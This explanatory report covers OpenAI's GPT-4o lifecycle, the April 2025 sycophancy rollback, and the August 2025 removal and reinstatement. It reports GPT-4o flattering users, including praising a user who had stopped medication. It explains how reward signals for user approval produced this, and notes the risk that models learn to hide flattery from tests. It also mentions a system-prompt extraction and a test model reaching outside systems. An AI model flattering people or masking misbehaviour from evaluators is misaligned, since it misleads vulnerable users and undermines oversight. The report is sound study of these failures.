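# User dependence and backlash after the 2025 GPT-4o retirement and reinstatement

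## What is GPT-4o, and what does withdrawing a model involve?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and other data to converse in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024 and used it as the standard model in ChatGPT, its chat service, for more than a year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days after an outcry, and removed it permanently in February 2026. The episode raises the question of how far users' dependence on a model limits a developer's ability to withdraw it, even when the model turns out to be unsafe.

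### One name, several models

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a single neural network handled text, images and sound. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature used three models in sequence, one to turn speech into text, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. This setup lost the speaker's tone, could not laugh or sing, and took 5.4 seconds on average to answer when GPT-4 wrote the reply. GPT-4o averaged 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person. On English text it did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, an existing OpenAI model, but it cost half as much to use through the API, and OpenAI included it in ChatGPT's free tier.

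GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and 641 days passed between its launch and final retirement, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The paper studies the Keep4o campaign, in which users organised under that hashtag to keep or restore the model. Apart from ChatGPT's original model, no default has lasted longer. The 641 days are a calendar span that includes the gap in August 2025, and the figure applies only to paying users because OpenAI did not restore the model to anyone else.

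OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the August 2024 version, but that it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed. The January version was trained on data up to June 2024 instead of November 2023, and used more emoji. In March, OpenAI described the model as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. Users who asked for "4o" back in August 2025 were therefore, in practice, asking for a rather different model from the one released in May 2024.

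### The app and the API

People use OpenAI's models mainly through the ChatGPT app or the API. In the app, OpenAI decides which models users can choose from in a menu called the model picker, and which model answers if they don't choose one. The API is a paid interface that lets developers' own software call a model. The developer specifies the model, usually as a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A snapshot keeps behaving in much the same way until OpenAI shuts it down.

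A few API names instead point to a model that changes over time. The name chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was running, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026, chat-latest points to ChatGPT's current model. OpenAI recommends other models for production software.

OpenAI's current policy also gives API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require something faster. ChatGPT users had no such timetable in August 2025. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote at the time, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, while the API continued to serve them.

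OpenAI has since been removing GPT-4o from the API in stages. Its public schedule, *Deprecations*, lists end dates of 17 February 2026 for chatgpt-4o-latest and 23 October 2026 for the original May 2024 snapshot. The last two text snapshots, from August and November 2024, are due to end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced that date on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although it promises six in its own policy for generally available models.

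As of early December 2026, developers can still call GPT-4o, but not the version most ChatGPT users remember. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated snapshot. It never did, as Wu notes, and the newest fixed version is still the one from November 2024. The later version lost its last ordinary API route when chatgpt-4o-latest shut down, four days after the model left the app, so "still available in the API" was true but less useful to those users than it sounded.

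Resellers also offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft, for example, provides them through its Azure cloud service and lists its own retirement dates. In March 2025, a customer asked which of two listed retirement dates for a version of GPT-4o to plan around (Zhai, 2025, *Clarification on GPT-4o (2024-05-13) Model Retirement Date*).

### From a changed instruction to a shutdown

Withdrawal here means any act by which a developer ends or restricts users' access to a model already in use. The mildest form changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT places before every conversation. OpenAI can change a model's conversational style by rewriting this prompt, as it did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Calling this a withdrawal stretches the word, but everyone using the app loses the old style at once. Developers who write their own instructions for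 the API may notice no difference, and OpenAI can undo the change by restoring the old prompt.

A rollback replaces a recent version of a model with an earlier one. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Users lose a version they have had for only days, so they have had little time to form habits around it. The developer can reverse a rollback fairly easily if it keeps both versions, but it has no reason to if the newer one was faulty.

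Changing the default takes no models away from people who use the picker to choose for themselves, but many never do. Willison observed that the confusing menu had left many users on GPT-4o simply because it was the default. When GPT-5 became the default, OpenAI gave the picker only to paying tiers, so for free users, changing the default had the same effect as removing the old model. A provider can undo a change of default by changing a setting.

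Routing, in which the service chooses which model answers a given message, is harder to see because the name in the menu doesn't change. ChatGPT will tell a user which model is active if asked. Wu records that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. Routing affects only some conversations, but those are likely to be the ones that matter most to a user attached to a particular model. OpenAI can switch routing off at will.

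By retiring a model, most people mean removing it from the picker. Users keep their old conversations, but a successor model continues them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, individual subscribers lost access immediately. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task. API access did not change that day. ChatGPT's voice and image features, which run on related but separate models, also remained available.

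A developer can easily reverse this kind of removal while it still runs the model for other customers, as OpenAI did for API customers in August 2025. Computing capacity can limit who gets a model back, however. When OpenAI brought back other old models that month, it offered the large GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers because "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models), chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a post that Willison quotes.

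Ending API access is the most complete form of withdrawal. From the shutdown date, the model stops answering requests, and any software that still depends on it fails. Customers also lose any versions they have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after that date. Otherwise, OpenAI can bring the model back only if it has kept the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even then, customers who have already rebuilt their software around a replacement have little reason to return.

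All of this assumes that the developer alone controls the weights. Once it publishes them, anyone with a copy can run the model. That is why *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 proposal for handling dangerous models after release, leaves out open models such as Llama-2: the restrictions *Deployment corrections* (2023) discusses are largely unenforceable there. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's weights, so it had every one of these forms at its disposal. It used several of them:

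- 29 April 2025: rollback of an update to GPT-4o released four days earlier, over sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.
- 7 August 2025: removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5. Altman promised its return to paying users the next day, and by 12 August it was back in their picker.
- 13 February 2026: retirement from ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2026) had announced on 29 January.

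### Promises to pull a model

Developers' safety plans rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified protective step if a specified danger sign appears. Karnofsky explains the idea at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He helped develop it in 2023 and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that make such commitments.

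In his worked example, the danger sign, or "tripwire", is a model that can coach a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

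OpenAI released GPT-4o under an if-then commitment to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. In OpenAI's launch scorecard, GPT-4o scored medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of those categories measured flattery or emotional reliance on the model, which were the problems that emerged. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes, and that harms that build up through many smaller incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting.

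Rules like this mostly apply before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But the "if" can also be met after release, because testers may miss some of what a model can do and, as Karnofsky notes, later enhancements can add capabilities it lacked at launch. Keeping the commitment may then mean withdrawing a model that people are using. *Deployment corrections* urged leading developers to build the capacity to respond to this situation in advance, with measures that start at blocking particular users.

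*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. Two current documents are vague about withdrawing models already released. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even outside the scenarios it lists. This does not commit the company to pausing, and "pausing deployment" could equally mean holding back the next model or recalling the present one. An earlier version of the policy had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "mitigate and contain incidents" but does not name withdrawal as a way of doing so.

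Even a firmer commitment would be useful only to the extent that the developer could act on it. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No customers relied on the result of that run for work or friendship. Withdrawing a released model, by contrast, takes something from people who have it, many of whom pay for it and can complain in public. If the developer gives in to them, the commitment fails to secure the withdrawal it was made for. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments will in the long run stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and a popular model already on sale is one of those opportunities.

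Contracts can limit a developer's ability to withdraw a model. These include legal agreements with business customers, deployment partnerships and sales of dedicated capacity. A developer can anticipate such limits and write exceptions into the contracts. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its API notice periods for safety reasons, and Anthropic has a designated officer review major contracts for consistency with its safety policy. Non-contractual limits are pressures against withdrawal that come from users, revenue, reputation or concern for users' welfare, and contract review can't remove them. The limits in August 2025 were non-contractual. When Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, he cited what users had told the company and mentioned no agreement that required it.

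## How did OpenAI withdraw the sycophantic update of April 2025?

Users demanded that OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that they posted its answers online as jokes. OpenAI finished the rollback on 29 April and published an account of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's account "relatively thin". OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and covered the training and testing in much more depth.

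### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI makes each new version of GPT-4o by post-training, which means further training a base model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or by existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

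The score combines several reward signals, which OpenAI uses to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They involved memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations), fresher data and better use of user feedback. The feedback changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened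 its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, it averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the thumbs signal carries more than a third of the weight. This also explains how changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Two changes that each shifted a fifth of the weight towards what users like would be harmless alone, but together they would shift two fifths, which is enough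 to favour flattery.

In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", while in the second it blamed the combination of changes. New York Times reporting supports the first explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the teams that analyzed the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

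People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that researchers had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. If so, the thumbs signal added to an existing pressure to win users' approval, and removing the April update would not remove all of that pressure.

### Why testing missed it

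Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks. In offline evaluations, it graded the model's answers to a fixed set of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In safety evaluations, whose results could block a launch, it focused on malicious users seeking harmful help, but also tested how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked with the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of everyone else.

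The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to echo the user, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse as a failure of foresight, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

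Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers built many candidate versions of the update from slightly different recipes, then narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

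An A/B test of this kind was badly suited to catching the fault. Training had rewarded answers that pleased people immediately, and the test measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. To find the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on users' immediate reactions, and the only one it had was its own staff's judgement.

Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH, the April update, felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's second post-mortem confirms that some expert testers felt this way and that the company launched the update anyway because users who had tried it responded positively, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

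The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. But the warning that managers overruled was specific in the Times account and vague in OpenAI's. OpenAI's post-mortem also doesn't mention return rates, beyond listing "usage patterns" among what A/B tests measure.

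Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former chief technologists and science advisers at US government agencies, presents the failure as part of a longer decline in safety work at OpenAI. It cites the departure of safety researchers during 2024 and a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These changes may have contributed, but OpenAI's own explanation doesn't depend on them. More time on the same tests would have produced the same good scores, because none of them measured flattery.

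### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update, HH, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The release notes described better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Altman wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but admitted almost immediately that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

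Users soon supplied examples of the sycophancy. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another proposed selling literal "shit on a stick", which the model called "genius" in a long answer that Willison picked out as a favourite. In a more troubling example from the Georgetown Law brief, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

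Many of these users were trying to provoke a ridiculous answer, so their posts show what HH would do when baited but are weak evidence of how often it did so in ordinary use. Some people encountered the sycophancy without looking for it. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal". Goldman admitted enjoying the praise until wondering whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

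OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt. A pseudonymous hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. According to Goldman, the earlier text told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this, although Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

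A new prompt takes effect quickly, but its effect is limited. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights and instructions can't simply turn it off. OpenAI made a similar point in August, writing that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began replacing HH. The change took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that free users had the older version back by Tuesday morning and everyone had it by late Tuesday. This was fast for a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already reduced the harm on Sunday night with a measure that didn't require retraining or replacing the model.

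### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had more or less admitted this on the Sunday, when he blamed "the last couple of" updates in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. HH, the withdrawn update, was only the most recent of these. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model "remained sycophantic" after the rollback.

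OpenAI could have reverted to a version older than GG, the March update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it chose GG to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's release notes for 27 March had advertised those gains, along with cleaner code and a better grasp of what users meant. Each update changes both ability and personality, so going back far enough to remove all the recent flattery would also have made the model worse at technical work. OpenAI replaced the April update with GG and an adjusted system prompt.

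OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5 in August, gives the best available measurement of the sycophancy that remained after the rollback. On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, "the most recent GPT-4o model" scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent rarer with GPT-5 among free users and 75 percent rarer among paying users. The release notes list no new version of GPT-4o after the rollback, only a May change to its instructions for generating images, so the comparison was very likely with GG.

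The offline result may favour GPT-5, because OpenAI trained that model using its own sycophancy score as a reward signal. The figures from real traffic are less open to this objection. They show a rate about 70 percent lower for GPT-5, so the restored GPT-4o still had considerable room for improvement. OpenAI has not published a score for the withdrawn update on the same test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

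GG therefore remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August, and some users had mental health crises during long conversations with ChatGPT in that period. GG was also most likely the version of GPT-4o that users wanted back when OpenAI removed the model in August.

### Why nobody fought to keep HH

The April rollback shows that OpenAI could withdraw a model version from all its users in about a day. It met none of the resistance that followed in August, and the difference had little to do with how dangerous either version was.

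Public pressure favoured withdrawal. The most vocal users hated HH, journalists were pursuing the story, and more embarrassing screenshots appeared every day. Keeping the update would have damaged OpenAI's reputation more than pulling it. The complaints did not necessarily reflect what most users thought, since people in the A/B test had preferred HH and returned to it more often. But those who enjoyed it had used it for less than a week, so few could have formed a friendship with it distinct from their relationship with the previous version of ChatGPT.

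Users also lost very little when OpenAI withdrew the update. GG had been everyone's default until a few days earlier, and OpenAI still had it ready to run. It had the same name and much the same manner, so people who liked a warm, encouraging ChatGPT still had one. If OpenAI had returned to a much drier version from 2024, it would have tested users' attachment more severely and might have learned earlier how strong it was.

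### What became of the promise to block launches

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on human judgement or indirect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This was in effect an if-then commitment for the kind of harm that its formal risk framework had left out. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

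GPT-5 was the first major model for which OpenAI reported training against sycophancy and published a score for it. When OpenAI updated GPT-5's default chat model in October 2025, it added evaluations for mental health and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. By July 2026 it was testing these in long simulated conversations, in which a second program played a difficult user and graders checked every answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship model, Sol, followed the company's policy on emotional reliance in 95.3 percent of its messages, up from 91.5 percent for GPT-5.5 but below the 98.5 percent of GPT-5.4. OpenAI designed the conversations to be hard, so error rates in normal use should be much lower.

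That document has no section on sycophancy and does not specify how bad a score would have to be to stop a release. Sol scored 85.6 percent on self-harm, the lowest of the seven models compared, and OpenAI released it. A test with no published threshold is weak evidence of a promise to block launches, though the company may have had good reasons for the release, such as safeguards outside the model or better results elsewhere.

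OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that deals more directly with the weakness of the 2025 offline tests. Researchers took real conversations, deleted the old model's last answer, had a candidate model write a new one, and counted how often it misbehaved. Across 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of those OpenAI later observed. The company says the results have informed its decisions about deployment.

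The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, but flattery as common as HH's would be well above that rate. The method would still detect it only if graders were looking for it or an automated search for new problems flagged it. The method also replays only one answer at a time, whereas OpenAI, in its first post-mortem, had blamed a failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

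The clearest use of the word "blocking" since then is in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra. The overview describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" as part of a set of protections against the model taking harmful actions in cyberspace. It doesn't mention tone or flattery.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. In August 2026 it published safety evaluations for an incremental update to ChatGPT, including its first tests dedicated to users under 18, which fits its statement that there is no such thing as a small launch. But between February and May 2026 it made four updates to ChatGPT's faster "Instant" models, all of which changed the models' style. The release notes for those updates describe improvements and list no known limitations.

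Outsiders have had little means of checking the rest. According to the Georgetown Law brief of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had warned in Goldman's article that training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". If so, a model could score better on sycophancy tests because its flattery had become subtler.

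The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. None of OpenAI's later safety documents described here mentions a launch that the company stopped because a model was too flattering.

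## Why was GPT-4o removed in August 2025 and back within days?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT's default model was still GPT-4o, probably the version OpenAI had restored that April. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app the same day because it wanted a single system to choose the model for the user. About a day later, after subscribers protested, it promised to bring GPT-4o back. It could do this quickly because it had never stopped running the model for other customers.

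### From launch to reinstatement

OpenAI's launch notice, which Willison quoted, listed eight models that would leave the app: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Users kept their old conversations, but these now opened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. A GPT-4o chat continued in GPT-5, and an o3 chat continued in GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI gave users no notice period for these removals, but in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2025) for the same day, it gave them 30 days' warning that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud.

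On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. Pleas for GPT-4o were the biggest recurring theme, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. One user wrote that GPT-5 "is wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman replied that OpenAI was "working on something now". Shortly before noon in California, he promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. He said OpenAI would watch how much they used it when deciding how long to keep it. Altman repeated the promise that day in a post on X, reproduced in Willison (2025), where he also said OpenAI would double Plus users' limits on GPT-5 and announced fixes to the new system.

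Over the weekend, Plus users could switch GPT-4o back on with the "show legacy models" setting. Altman also admitted on X that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's traits mattered to people (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). On Sunday 10 August he announced much higher limits for reasoning models, and on Monday he published a long statement about users' attachment to particular models.

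On 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model picker by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Three days later, the company gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality.

### Why OpenAI wanted a single system

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called the old model picker a "very confusing mess" at a press briefing before the launch. The following week, the journalist Heath asked Turley why OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o all at once (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*). Turley said the main aim was simplicity, because ordinary users had repeatedly told OpenAI that they found it overwhelming to work out which model suited which question.

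Figures that Altman released on 10 August (quoted in Willison, 2025) support this explanation. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day, so most people were not using the models best suited to hard problems. After the launch, those shares rose to 7 and 24 percent. The increase doesn't prove that users wanted reasoning models, because the new system could select one without asking.

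OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was therefore several models under one name. Leaving eight older models in the menu beside it would have kept the confusion the router was meant to end.

Turley told Heath that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing", though he conceded that old models cost something to serve. Cost may still have mattered, because chips running an old model can't run GPT-5 at the same time, and OpenAI was short of chips. Altman warned that weekend of a severe capacity crunch, and days later he told reporters that the company had better models it couldn't offer for lack of capacity. Some users suspected that the router existed to send them to cheaper models. Altman's usage figures count against this, because they show far more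 people using reasoning models, which generally need more computing per answer. The shortage probably made a shorter menu more attractive to OpenAI, but the public evidence fits Turley's account better than a plan to cut costs.

Neither Altman nor Turley presented the removal as a safety measure, though OpenAI had conceded in a post shortly before the launch that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Turley told Heath that he would love to keep GPT-4o if there was no "major reason" to retire it. When OpenAI reversed course, it therefore gave up a simpler menu but did not have to retract an announced safety decision. A company might resist users harder if it had already told them that a model was dangerous.

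### What went wrong with the router

The router, which Altman also called the autoswitcher, broke on launch day and was down for "a chunk of the day". As a result, he wrote, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He didn't describe the fault in detail, but the fast model probably answered questions that should have gone to the reasoning model.

Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the point at which the router treats a question as hard enough for slower reasoning. This suggests that the router had been choosing badly even when it worked. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that the router might also be sending parts of one query to different models and combining answers that didn't quite agree, but could not confirm this. Users couldn't check either, because ChatGPT did not yet show which model had answered.

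The fault makes the first reactions hard to interpret. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that people were judging GPT-5, its router or GPT-5 Thinking, often without saying which, while OpenAI kept changing the router and usage limits from day to day. Some of Thursday's anger about stupid answers was about a breakdown that Altman said would stop affecting users on Friday. But the repair didn't settle the argument over GPT-4o. In a Saturday update, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reported that users were still split over whether the standard GPT-5 chat model was any better.

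### Who got GPT-4o back

The launch notice implied that the old models were leaving everyone's account, but customers on the more expensive plans kept them. Turley said OpenAI had insisted on keeping them for Pro, the $200-a-month plan, where it expected its power users to be. He said the company's mistake was not realising how many power users it had on other plans. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported that Team and Enterprise customers also had the old models from the start. Enterprise and education customers were due to keep them for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. The prices below come from VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

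| Plan | Older models at launch on 7 August | Older models from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | None |
| Plus ($20 a month) | None | GPT-4o by default; GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through a setting |
| Team ($30 a month) | Available | As for Plus |
| Pro ($200 a month) | Available | As for Plus, and GPT-4.5 |
| Enterprise and Edu | Available for 60 days | GPT-4o by default |

Free users had to pay at least $20 a month to get GPT-4o back, but BGR's *Don't Like ChatGPT 5?* noted that people who used ChatGPT without logging in were still talking to GPT-4o. A free user could presumably have reached the model by signing out, but would then have lost access to the conversations and memories saved in the account. Those may have been much of what someone attached to a familiar companion valued.

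Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* speculated that the episode might have been a way to sell subscriptions. This is unlikely, because OpenAI took GPT-4o away from Plus subscribers too. A company trying to sell the $20 plan would hardly have started by removing the model that made it attractive.

Reinstating GPT-4o was cheap because OpenAI was still running it for API customers and for ChatGPT Pro and Team subscribers. OpenAI mostly just had to give Plus subscribers an option that other plans already had. The remaining expense was computing for people who switched back, and limiting the offer to subscribers kept that down.

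### Which complaint each concession answered

People were angry about several things, but in January 2026 OpenAI named only two. It wrote that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Reinstating GPT-4o addressed both complaints, at least for paying users.

OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself for users who found it cold. On launch day it had introduced four optional personalities, including a "warm and laid-back" one called Listener, but these did little to quiet the protest. An update on 15 August added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start" to the default personality. OpenAI reported that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. Altman had said he wanted GPT-5 to feel warmer but not as annoying to most users as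 GPT-4o, though some users may have missed the qualities he was trying to leave out.

Users also complained about usage limits, an issue separate from the model's personality. At launch, Plus subscribers who manually selected GPT-5 Thinking could send it only 200 messages a week. OpenAI raised this to 3,000. BGR reported that the limit for ordinary GPT-5 messages rose from 80 to 160 every three hours. Altman also promised on 10 August that limits for every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5, which implies that some had fallen.

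Other subscribers objected to losing their workflows. One person who cancelled Plus had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and asked what kind of company "deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* was unsympathetic to the emotional complaints but treated this one as reasonable. The setting that restored o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 12 August resolved most of this complaint, but the subscriber would still have needed Pro to get GPT-4.5.

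OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5, so anyone who distrusted the router could avoid it. Altman promised that ChatGPT would also show which model was answering. But the model picker, which OpenAI had set out to simplify, now held three GPT-5 modes and GPT-4o, with more models available through the settings. Turley defended the result by comparing it with Apple's macOS, which is simple for most people but has advanced controls for those who look for them.

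Users also objected to the lack of warning. Altman responded by promising "plenty of notice" but didn't say how much. Turley told Heath that ChatGPT had grown so large that people needed some predictability, as OpenAI's API and enterprise customers already had, but he set no date for retiring GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* proposed at least several months' notice, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm.

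Advance notice does not guarantee that users will accept a withdrawal. Users had the full 30 days' notice that Standard Voice Mode would be retired, but on 9 September OpenAI kept it because it had heard that the feature was "special to some folks".

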